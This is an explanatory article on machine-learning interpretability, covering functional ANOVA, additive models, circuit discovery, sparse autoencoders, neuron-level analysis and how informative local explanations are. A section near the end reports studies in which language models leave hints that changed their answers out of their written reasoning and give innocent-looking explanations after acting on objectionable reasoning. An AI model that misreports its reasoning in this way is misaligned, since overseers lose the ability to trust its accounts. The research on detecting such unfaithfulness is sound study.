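f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

The first term is a constant. Each fᵢ depends on one feature and each fᵢⱼ on a pair, and the sum continues up to a term that depends on all the features. If only the terms with one or two features matter, people can plot each one and read the model's behaviour over all inputs from the plots.

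When features are independent, one can work out the terms in order, starting with those that involve the fewest features. The constant is the model's average output. A single-feature term is the average output for people with a given value of that feature, minus the constant. A pair term is the average output for people with given values of both features, minus the constant and the two single-feature terms. Terms with more features follow the same pattern.

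For the three-vote lender, let a, b and c be the votes on income, payment record and credit history, each +1 for yes and −1 for no. Let the output be +1 for approval and −1 for refusal. Suppose all eight possible combinations of votes are equally likely.

- The lender approves half of them, so the constant is 0.
- It approves three-quarters of those with a steady income, so their average output is ¾ − ¼ = ½. For those without one it is −½. The income term is therefore ½a, and the other two single-feature terms are ½b and ½c.
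- Applicants with a steady income and no missed payments always get +1, which is already the sum of their two single-feature terms. The other combinations leave nothing over either, so every pair term is zero.
- The remainder is a three-way term, −½abc.

The complete formula is

f = ½(a + b + c) − ½abc

In *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, O'Donnell and Tan (2012) derive the same formula and prove that every function of yes-or-no features has exactly one expansion of this kind. For the applicant (1,1,0), the single-feature terms add up to ½ and the three-way term adds the other ½. Each tree uses only one feature, but the vote creates an interaction among all three features. This interaction accounts for a quarter of the variance in the lender's decisions.

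The formula also shows where the earlier Shapley values came from. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) identifies the terms with Harsanyi dividends from game theory, and Shapley values split each dividend equally among the features in its term. For (1,1,0), A gets ½ from its own term and a third of the three-way term's ½, which makes 2/3. Approval and refusal are two units apart here but were one unit apart before, so halving 2/3 gives the 1/3 found earlier. For C, the sum is −½ + 1/6 = −1/3, and half of that is −1/6. Each score mixes a feature's own effect with its share of the joint effect, and nobody can separate the two from the scores alone.

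The full sum is often too long to read. With 20 features, it has one constant, 20 single-feature terms, 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,576 terms in all. The method is useful only if most of these are zero or negligible. In the experiments reported in *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026), the low-order terms often captured most of the signal in a model's output.

### Why the split depends on the applicants

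With yes and no coded as 1 and 0 again, the three-vote lender's rule is also

AB + AC + BC − 2ABC

Both formulas give the same decision for every applicant, but the second measures effects from the applicant (0,0,0) instead of from the average. It has pair terms and no single-feature terms, so a reader who saw only that formula might conclude that no feature matters on its own.

*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows that one model can have contradictory readings because the same effect can be placed in a pair term or in single-feature terms. For example, "A and B" looks like a different kind of interaction from "A or B", but both can be written as the same single-feature effects plus an XOR term, which has the same strength but opposite sign in the two cases. The paper defines a pure interaction as variance that no smaller set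 of features can account for. To find it, the paper's algorithm takes the table for a pair term, subtracts the average of each row and column, and adds those averages to the single-feature terms, repeating until every row and column averages zero. This doesn't change the model's predictions.

In one model of California house prices, the joint term for latitude and longitude originally put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. The error disappeared after the algorithm moved the separate effects of latitude and longitude out of that term.

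An average requires a population, though, and a different population gives a different split. Suppose 90 per cent of the lender's applicants have a long credit history, while the other two features remain evenly divided and all three are independent. The average of c is then 0.8, and the split becomes

f = 0.4 + ½a + ½b + ½(c − 0.8) − 0.4ab − ½ab(c − 0.8)

Multiplying this out gives the original formula, so the lender's rule is unchanged. But income and payment record now have their own interaction term, which accounts for 19 per cent of the variance, and the three-way term's share has fallen from 25 to 11 per cent. This makes sense because most applicants already have one yes and need only a steady income or a clean record to get a second.

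The choice of population also matters for real data. Lengerich and colleagues trained models to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending that US courts use in bail decisions. The apparent strength of the single-feature effects changed considerably when the researchers weighted combinations of features by their frequency in the data instead of equally. An auditor who reports "the effect of age" from such a model should therefore also report the population used to calculate it.

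Dependent features also make the split harder. Wassily Hoeffding's classical version assumes that the features are independent. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) extends it to dependent features, but has to exclude cases in which some features completely determine others, such as the earlier example in which a steady income and home ownership always went together.

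### How depth limits interactions and a cut-off removes the limit

In a boosted model, each leaf of a tree two levels deep depends on at most two tests, so neither the tree nor a sum of a thousand such trees contains an interaction among three features. Lengerich and colleagues use tree depth to control the interactions in their models, choosing trees with a single test to exclude interactions and trees of depth two to allow only pairs. With 20 features, a score from depth-two trees has at most 211 terms, however many trees there are. These are a constant, 20 terms for single features and 190 for pairs.

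This limit applies to the score, not to a decision based on it. The three-vote lender's vote count, a + b + c, has no interactions. The three-way term appears only when the lender applies the two-vote threshold.

The effect is much larger with 21 equal votes. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026) gives a formula for the terms of a majority vote, in which only terms involving an odd number of features are nonzero. That leaves 1,048,576 terms for 21 votes, including one that involves all 21 features. The single-feature terms still account for about 65 per cent of the variance, so a plot of them would be a fair summary of the lender's general behaviour. The rest of the variance is spread over more than a million terms, and a close decision may depend on many of them.

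Changing the scale of the output can also remove an interaction. If a lender multiplies the probability of default by the amount owed to get its expected loss, the two interact. The logarithm of the product is the sum of two logarithms, so they don't interact on that scale. Lengerich and colleagues confirmed that their algorithm finds no interaction in the logarithmic version. Whether two features interact therefore depends partly on which output someone wants to explain.

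### Models built as sums

Instead of splitting a finished model, a lender can train one that is a short sum from the start. A generalized additive model, which Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced in the 1980s, has the form

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each f is a curve that can take any shape, so the effect of age might rise until 40 and then level off. To explain an applicant's score, one looks up the applicant's value on each curve and adds the results. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) notes that a model with no interactions splits into single-feature effects in only one way, which avoids the ambiguity described above.

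The main versions differ in how they make the curves. The classical ones use splines, which are smooth curves made by joining short polynomial pieces. The explainable boosting machine, which *InterpretML* (2019) introduced, uses boosted trees. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes the training as a round robin in which a small tree on one feature corrects some of the remaining error, then a small tree on the next feature does the same, and the cycle repeats many times. The software can also detect useful pairs of features and add a term for each pair. According to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), it supports three-way terms too but leaves them out of its global plots, so those plots are incomplete for models that have them.

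*Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) proposes a model that gives each feature its own small neural network and adds up the networks' outputs. Additive models may or may not be as accurate as unrestricted ones.

Additive models are easier to read, but some explanations of them are still hard to compute. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) found in *Additive Models Explained* that the difficulty depends on the kinds of features and curves in the model.

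| Task | Few possible values per feature | Continuous features, splines | Continuous features, networks or boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Find a smallest sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-hard |
| Find a smallest contrastive reason | P | P | NP-complete |
| Shapley values for the score | P | P | #P-complete |
| Shapley values for the decision | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

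The first three tasks reduce to finding the lowest and highest points of each curve. If a feature has ten possible values, software can try all ten, and for a spline it can use calculus. The curve of a network with one input can have many bends, and finding its lowest point is hard in the worst case. The last row is hard for every kind of curve because a decision applies a cut-off to the sum. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz point out that grouping continuous features into bands moves a model into the first column, where rounding the coefficients to a few digits makes even the last row manageable.

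For neural additive models with continuous features, *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses a network verifier to bound how far each curve could push the score towards the opposite decision. It then ranks the features by these bounds, as one can for a linear model, and holds the highest-ranked ones fixed. The number of verifier queries grows at most linearly with the size of the model. On HELOC, a dataset about home-equity lines of credit, the smallest sufficient reasons averaged 5.6 features. Freeing features one at a time in a fixed order left an average of 15.6 features fixed, but took less than half as long.

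They also tested the usual way of reading these models, which is to plot each curve from sample points. When they replaced the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples per query, the reasons for HELOC shrank to 3.0 features, but only about a quarter of the reasons were actually sufficient. A plot drawn from sample points will miss a dip that falls between two of them.

### Smallest reasons when features interact

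The ranking works because, in a purely additive model, the most that freeing a feature can change the output is the same whatever else is free. With a pair term for income and debt, the effect of freeing income can depend on whether debt is also free, so no single ranking is valid. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study models that are sums of small networks, each of which reads a few features. They prove that finding a smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᴾ-hard even if the number of features per network never exceeds some fixed constant. By this measure, such a model is as hard to explain as an unrestricted neural network.

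The proof resembles the construction that turned a formula into a forest, but uses a small network for each condition instead of a tree. Each network outputs 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the sum starts at −½. The score is then positive exactly when the formula is true, so a sufficient reason for a positive prediction is a set of feature values that guarantees the formula is true. Finding the smallest such set is known to be Σ₂ᴾ-hard. The theorem does not specify how large the constant must be, so it does not settle whether pair terms alone are enough to make the problem this hard.

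Refaeli and colleagues offer two ways around this result. One is to set a stricter condition for a reason than ordinary sufficiency. Their example is a model with three yes-or-no features and two parts, one that uses x₁ and x₂ and another that uses x₂ and x₃. The model predicts yes when the score is zero or more. For the input (1,0,1), the proposed reason holds x₁ and x₃ fixed, so only x₂ can change.

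| Value of x₂ | First part | Second part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in both parts | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 in both parts | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| 0 in the first, 1 in the second | −2 | −2 | −4 |

The first two rows are the only real possibilities, and both give a yes, so x₁ and x₃ are a sufficient reason. A strongly sufficient reason must also give a yes in the third row, where each part gets its own copy of x₂. The pair fails this test, even though no input corresponds to that row. Every strongly sufficient reason is also sufficient, but it may include features that an ordinary sufficient reason could leave out.

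Splitting the model this way lets software examine each part separately. For every choice of which features in a part are free to vary, a verifier bounds how much that part could lower the score. An optimiser then finds the smallest set of features to hold fixed so that the total drop in the score cannot overturn the decision. It runs once with optimistic bounds and once with pessimistic ones. If the two answers have different sizes, the verifier tightens the bounds and the optimiser runs again. The number of rounds is at most linear in the size of the model.

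On small problems, strongly sufficient reasons include few extra features compared with ordinary sufficient reasons. For California Housing, which has eight features, strongly sufficient reasons averaged 1.57 features, while ordinary ones found by exhaustive search averaged 1.26.

The other way keeps the ordinary definition but requires sparse interactions. The software merges any parts that share a feature, so a term for income and debt and a term for debt and age become one group of three features. No feature then appears in two groups, so the problem of separate copies cannot arise. The same procedure then finds a truly smallest sufficient reason, again in at most a linear number of rounds. The groups must be small because the work within a group can double with each added feature. Even a model with few interactions can have a large group, since 19 pair terms in a chain can link 20 features.

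Refaeli and colleagues compared the sparse method with the one-at-a-time method, also called greedy search, on models with pair terms. The table gives averages for two of their nine datasets, COMPAS (13 features) and HELOC (22 features).

| Method | COMPAS, features held | COMPAS, time | HELOC, features held | HELOC, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse method | 2.6 | 40 s | 4.6 | 710 s |
| Greedy, fixed order | 4.1 | 1,334 s | 12.1 | 2,991 s |
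| Greedy, least sensitive feature first | 3.1 | 168 s | 13.7 | 3,216 s |

All three methods explain the same models, which are 68 per cent accurate on COMPAS and 74 per cent on HELOC. The sparse method gives much shorter reasons than greedy search on HELOC but only somewhat shorter ones on COMPAS, at least when greedy search uses its better order. Greedy search averaged 50 minutes or more per case on HELOC, close to the one-hour limit used in similar runs, so some of its reasons may be long only because it ran out of time.

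The paper describes its models as much more accurate than additive models without interactions. On COMPAS, their accuracy was 68.0 per cent, up from 66.5, or 16 more correct predictions among 1,056 defendants.

The researchers had chosen the sparse structure of these models. To test whether it also arises from data, they trained ordinary networks on diabetes and heart-disease records, detected the strongest interactions, and fitted new models that used only those interactions. The resulting groups had three or four features, and the method explained every case. The new models were about three percentage points less accurate than the networks. As with a pruned tree that stands in for a forest, the reasons are guaranteed only for the new models, not for the original networks.

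Larger interactions quickly become impractical. On bicycle hire data, the average time per case rose from 243 seconds with pair terms to 914 seconds with three-way terms. With four-way terms, the method produced a usable reason within an hour for only 32 per cent of cases.

### How far the guarantees reach

As in the earlier digit experiments, the certificates for COMPAS and HELOC cover only small changes to the input, with each continuous feature moving by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. Fixing an average of 4.6 features for HELOC therefore does not guarantee the same decision for all possible values of the other features.

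Refaeli and colleagues removed this limit in one experiment on the heart-disease data, letting each free continuous feature take any value in the range found in the training data. The average size of a strongly sufficient reason grew from 3.8 of the 13 features to 8.0, and the average computation time rose from 131 seconds to 303. The method still solved 60 of the 61 cases, compared with 51 for greedy search in a fixed order. They did not repeat the experiment for COMPAS or HELOC, or with the sparse method, so we don't know how many features a full guarantee would require for a defendant or a borrower.

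## Taking a neural network's internal computation apart

Mechanistic interpretability studies the steps a neural network takes to compute its outputs. Sums of readable terms, sufficient reasons and Shapley values do not describe these steps, because they are the same for any two networks that agree on every input, even if the networks compute their answers differently. Anthropic (2023) described the field's aim as breaking a network into components that are easier to understand than the whole, then working out what each component does and how they interact.

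The most obvious component is the neuron, another name for the units described earlier. An internal feature is a pattern, such as "this text is in French", that the network represents in one neuron or across many. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out a task.

### One function, several mechanisms

The small network for "exactly one of A and B" computes ReLU(A + B) − 2·ReLU(A + B − 1). Another network with two hidden units gives the same four answers:

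ReLU(A − B) + ReLU(B − A)

The table calls the first network's hidden units h₁ and h₂, as before, and the second network's g₁ and g₂.

| A | B | h₁ | h₂ | g₁ | g₂ | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first network counts how many features are true and cancels the count if both are. The second detects A without B and B without A. These four outputs don't reveal which mechanism a network uses, but the hidden values do, because the inputs (0,1) and (1,0) produce the same hidden values in the first network and different ones in the second.

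Looking inside doesn't always settle the matter, though. Suppose a network contains all four units and outputs the average of the two formulas:

½h₁ − h₂ + ½g₁ + ½g₂

Any output above ¼ counts as a yes. Either pair of units, g₁ and g₂ or h₁ and h₂, still gives the right answer in all four cases if the other pair is deleted. The network therefore contains two separate circuits for the task, and nothing in the weights makes one of them the real one.

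A single circuit can also be interpreted in more than one way. Since h₁ takes the values 0, 1 and 2, it can be described as counting the true features. Someone who records only whether each unit is above zero would instead say that h₁ computes OR, h₂ computes AND, and the output means "OR but not AND".

Researchers can test such an interpretation by copying an internal value from one run of the network into another and checking whether the output changes as the interpretation predicts. Several algorithms can pass this test perfectly for the same small trained network, and one algorithm can pass it in several places in the network. An engineer who only wants to predict or change the network's behaviour can use any interpretation that passes. The ambiguity is a bigger problem for someone who wants to know how the network reached its answer, because each interpretation gives a different account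 of it.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

A circuit may be useful even if it is not unique. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how much computation it takes to find one in a network made of ordinary layers. They call a circuit sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when all the other neurons are removed. A local circuit has to do this for one given input, and a global circuit for every input. In the four-unit network, h₁ alone is a sufficient circuit for (1,0), because it contributes ½. It is not a global circuit, because it also outputs yes for (1,1), where the whole network outputs no.

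| Task | One input | Every input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of at most k neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Find at most k neurons whose deletion changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Count the sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Check that deleting any k neurons from a given group changes nothing | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Find neurons that respond to one list of inputs but not to another | P | Open |
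| Find a sufficient circuit and one neuron it cannot do without | P | Open |

Under standard assumptions, finding a small sufficient circuit stays hard even if the network has few layers and the circuit has few neurons.

Approximation helps surprisingly little. Adolfi and colleagues prove, again under standard assumptions, that no fast method can always get within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest sufficient circuit. They also prove that no polynomial-time method can get as close as desired in percentage terms, even if it is allowed more time for greater accuracy. These limits hold even if the method can make random choices or fail on a small number of cases.

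For a single input, software can translate the search into a SAT problem, as it can for random forests, and the solver may be fast in practice. Finding a global sufficient circuit is too hard for such a direct translation. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference in difficulty partly explains why circuits that seem right on a test set are often wrong on other inputs. The circuit h₁ is a small example, since it gives the right answer for every input except (1,1).

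One well-known circuit-finding program deletes components one at a time, restoring a component only if the network's behaviour changes noticeably without it. The same approach works for strict sufficient reasons because holding more features fixed never destroys a guarantee. But adding neurons to a sufficient circuit can make it insufficient. In the four-unit network, deleting h₂ alone wrongly changes the answer for (1,1) to yes, because nothing cancels h₁ any more. Deleting h₁ as well makes the answer right again. A single pass that tries h₂ first therefore keeps h₂, then deletes h₁, and ends with h₂, g₁ and g₂, although g₁ and g₂ were enough. Nobody yet knows whether there is a fast method for finding a sufficient circuit with no superfluous neurons.

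The last row of the table describes a more modest goal, a "quasi-minimal" circuit. For one input, software can delete neurons in any order until the output changes, then put the last one back. That neuron is essential to the circuit that remains, but the others may do nothing. According to Adolfi and colleagues, existing programs are well suited to finding these circuits, which would explain why the programs' results are often too large and vary so much between tasks. Trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier than the worst case, but the researchers say the evidence so far is against this.

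### Searching for natural parts

A circuit also doesn't explain much if many of its neurons respond to unrelated things. Anthropic gives the example of a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

For years the leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more internal features than it has neurons. Each feature is represented by a direction, meaning a particular pattern of activity, instead of its own neuron. For example, two numbers can represent three features. Three arrows of length 1 start from the same point, 120 degrees apart, and each stands for one feature. When only the first feature is present, the two numbers are the coordinates of its arrow's tip. Measured along the three arrows, that tip is at 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU turns the negative values into zero, so only the first feature registers.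 When two features are present, each measures only ½. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and the information is lost. The scheme therefore works best when few features are present at once.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to untangle such patterns. It approximates the first network's list of activations, h, as a sum:

h ≈ b + z₁e₁ + z₂e₂ + … + z_F·e_F

Each e is a feature's direction, each z is how strongly that feature is active, and F is usually much larger than the number of activations. Training makes the sum accurate while keeping most z values at zero, so only a few features describe each input.

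The features an autoencoder finds depend partly on its random starting weights, which one would not expect if they were the network's natural parts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 features and saw the same data in the same order, but they started from different random weights. The researchers paired up the features and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). By this measure, 42 per cent of the features were shared. The share was 30 per cent for an autoencoder with 131,000 features on a larger model, Llama 3 8B.

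Even with nine autoencoders trained on the small model, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical run appeared in no other run. Many of these features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest counterpart in another run responded to fragments of words. Autoencoders with fewer features, longer training or an older design shared a larger proportion of their features.

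In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and found that a feature from one run reappeared in another about 75 per cent of the time. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, probably in part because the autoencoders were smaller and the test was more lenient, comparing only one of the two sets of directions that Paulo and Belrose used. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

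The features in that smaller group mattered little individually. Removing them damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many. Together, however, they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. The autoencoders seem to have found the same region and divided it differently. This division is arbitrary, so a list of these features is not a list of parts that the network must have.

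A plausible label does not prove that the network uses a feature. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders for untrained networks with random weights also produced features with plausible automatically generated descriptions. A direction in a network's activations also need not have a fixed meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single vector that steered a language model on four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths.

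### The return to neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". They estimate that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. They do not yet understand another 2 to 4 per cent.

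Cammarata argues that as neurons learn, they expand from detecting one pattern to detecting related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages might think the neuron mixed unrelated things. Cammarata also trained a new version of Inception with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping the model's size and data the same. In its last layer, 99 to 100 per cent of neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

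The 90 per cent figure depends on judgement. Cammarata says it changes with the cut-off for ignoring weak activations and with what counts as one thing. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so auditors could disagree about whether it responds to one thing or three.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, avoid part of this problem by examining what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the fourth evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. A neuron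 can still serve different purposes on different inputs, as the "John" neuron does, so this doesn't mean that 99 per cent of neurons have a single purpose.

Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off to see which ones a fact depends on. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but they found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. The explanation of a single answer may therefore be long but readable. Earlier researchers had taken the need to change many neurons as a sign that facts are spread across the network in a way people can't read.

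Neurons can also serve as the components of circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoder features do, and built software that traces circuits through them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, traced how earlier neurons drive a given neuron and how later ones use its output. They worked on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each piece of text through only some of its blocks of neurons, called experts. Three of their results show how much of the model's behaviour such an account covers:

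- Zeroing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent.
- Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would make it fire. The comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy.
- When the researchers switched a neuron off and put in activations that a model had guessed from the description, they recovered 73 per cent of the damage that anyone could hope to restore. This figure applies to strong activations, which are the ones the descriptions fit best.

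Keeping 7.8 per cent of the neurons still leaves 320 per layer for every token, or piece of text. In a model with 40 such layers, explaining one token in full would involve 12,800 neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold, so larger models may need longer explanations even if their neurons are tidier.

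Some of the disagreement may arise because researchers are examining different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that language models probably do compress features into shared directions (superposition), but in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. She expects that superposition in the neurons themselves would cause too much interference. If she is right, most neurons could be readable even though the signals passing between layers are not.

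Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability researchers no longer treat decomposing whole models as their main goal and have moved towards narrower questions, such as what caused a particular unwanted behaviour.

### Reasons that a model writes down

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading this text, called a chain of thought, seems much easier than analyzing the model's internal computation, and it can help explain the answer because the model uses it as input. But it can leave out something that affected the answer.

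The usual way to test whether a model's explanation is faithful is to add a hint to the question. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, such as a suggestion that the user favours a certain answer. The hint changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases. In each of these, the hint was a contrastive reason for the new answer, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

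In those cases, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint at rates ranging from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Rates also varied by the kind of hint, with models acknowledging only 35.5 per cent of the hints that relied on consistency and 53.9 per cent of those that relied on the user's opinion. Young also cites a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The range among the newer results suggests that low rates are not inevitable. Young found that a model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

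These percentages are less exact than they look because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answer usually won't see the hint acknowledged.

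Written reasoning can be unfaithful even without artificially planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined answers to ordinary questions for inconsistencies. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the same question with the rivers swapped, giving a different argument each time. At least one of the arguments is wrong, and the pattern suggests that something other than the arguments produced the answers. Models trained to reason at length did better on these tests but were not entirely faithful.

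If a model is asked afterwards why it gave an answer, its explanation may also be wrong. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that models can act on objectionable reasoning in their own text and then give an innocent-looking explanation.

Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. When a model solves a problem this way, a true explanation has to come from its internal computation.

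## What a reader can conclude from an explanation

Someone who receives a perfectly accurate explanation may still learn almost nothing from it about what the model would do in any other case. Suppose a lender scores applicants on income alone and approves anyone with at least 55 points. It gives one applicant two true facts: her score is 50, and at her present income the score rises at a rate of 2 points per £1,000. If t is the change in her income in thousands of pounds, the lender could be using either of these formulas:

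f(t) = 50 + 2t

g(t) = 50 + 2t − t²

At t = 0, both give a score of 50 and a gradient (rate of change) of 2. They differ everywhere else.

| Change in income | Score under f | Score under g |
|---|---|---|
| −£1,000 | 48 | 47 |
| +£1,000 | 52 | 51 |
| +£3,000 | 56 | 47 |
| +£5,000 | 60 | 35 |

Under f, a pay rise of £3,000 gets her the loan. Under g, her score never goes above 51, and the same pay rise lowers it. The explanation is true of both formulas, so she cannot tell from it whether to ask for more hours at work.

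### When an explanation is informative

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, turn this problem into a definition. The reader starts with some background knowledge, which they represent as a class F of functions the model might be, such as all decision trees. The prediction and then the explanation for a case x₀ each narrow the class:

F_predict = the functions in F that give the same prediction at x₀

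F_explain = the functions in F_predict that also have the same explanation at x₀

An explanation must do more than rule out a few functions to be informative. For example, a decision tree's output is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is nearly always zero. Learning that the gradient is zero at x₀ rules out only trees with a cut-off exactly there. The definition therefore compares the combinations of outputs that the functions in each set could give on a random sample of other cases. The explanation is informative if, with probability above zero, F_explain allows fewer combinations than F_predict.

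An explanation meets this requirement even if it restricts the model only in a tiny neighbourhood of x₀, yet many popular explanations don't meet it.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; all polynomials | Linear functions; functions whose gradient is bounded and changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP (interventional) | Trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
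| Anchor that holds less than 100% of the time | Trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor that always holds | None of those studied | Trees of any depth |
| Some counterfactual | Trees of any depth; continuous functions | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| The nearest counterfactual | None of those studied | Trees of any depth; continuous functions |

The proof for gradients generalises the example of f and g. It starts with a ball around the applicant that is small enough to contain none of the sampled cases. It then constructs a function that matches the lender's real function close to the applicant and, outside the ball, matches any other function that gives her the same score, with a smooth join between the two. The constructed function has the right score and gradient at the applicant, but can take any values on the sample. A limit on how fast the gradient can change rules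 out this construction.

SHAP does no better, even though it averages over the whole population. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's overall average and on its outputs for people who match her exactly on at least one feature. If every feature is continuous, a randomly chosen stranger matches her on none, and a deep enough tree can put that stranger in a separate leaf. The result holds even for additive models whose curves are trees of any depth. In these models, each SHAP value is the height of one curve at the applicant's value for that feature, minus the curve's average, so she learns one point on each curve, and the curve can jump immediately on either side of it.

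An anchor is a rule, such as "income above £30,000 and no debts", together with the share of people satisfying it who get the same decision. If the share is 100 per cent, the anchor is a sufficient reason stated in ranges instead of exact values, and everyone in those ranges gets the same decision. The nearest counterfactual is similarly informative, because everyone closer to the applicant than the counterfactual is must get the same decision as she did. These are also the explanations that take the most work to verify, as described earlier.

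Günther and colleagues prove that their negative results for gradients, SHAP and counterfactuals still hold when a reader collects any finite number of explanations. Their negative results for anchors also still hold if the anchors do not overlap.

### How far these results reach

A lender's model may not be an arbitrary function. It might be a forest of 500 trees, each ten tests deep, which is equivalent to a single tree at most 5,000 tests deep. The theorem shows that SHAP is informative for such forests, but the proof uses samples of about 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ cases, enough to fill every leaf the single tree could have. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a borrower would learn anything she could use. Günther and colleagues say that informativeness is necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient, and they leave open how to measure the amount of information.

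The definition also favours the negative results because it counts only what a reader can rule out with certainty. An engineer who thinks wild jumps are merely unlikely can still use a gradient as a clue when looking for bugs, and the researchers accept this use. They also work mainly with continuous features, whereas the three-vote lender has only eight possible applicants. A large sample will probably include all eight, and any explanation that rules out even one possible rule is informative.

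Their remedy is to report how stable an explanation is. Along with the gradient, the lender would state a radius r and a rate δ, and guarantee that within r of the applicant the gradient changes by at most δ per unit. Her score after a change of t is then at least

50 + 2t − ½δt²

If δ is 0.1 and r is £5,000, a pay rise of £3,000 brings her to at least 55.55 points, so she can count on the loan. If δ is 2, the guaranteed score never exceeds 51, so the explanation is still technically informative but doesn't help her.

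Someone also has to establish δ, which requires a proof that covers every point in a region, like those network verifiers produce. The gradient of a ReLU network is constant within each linear region and usually jumps at the border, so the guarantee is available only inside one linear region, which may be very small.

### Attributions and guesswork

SHAP has another weakness when a borrower wants to know what to change. SHAP values must add up to the score minus the average score (the efficiency axiom), so in a model that uses only income, income gets the whole difference. If the borrower scores 50 and the average is 40, her income gets +10, whether a pay rise would raise or lower her score.

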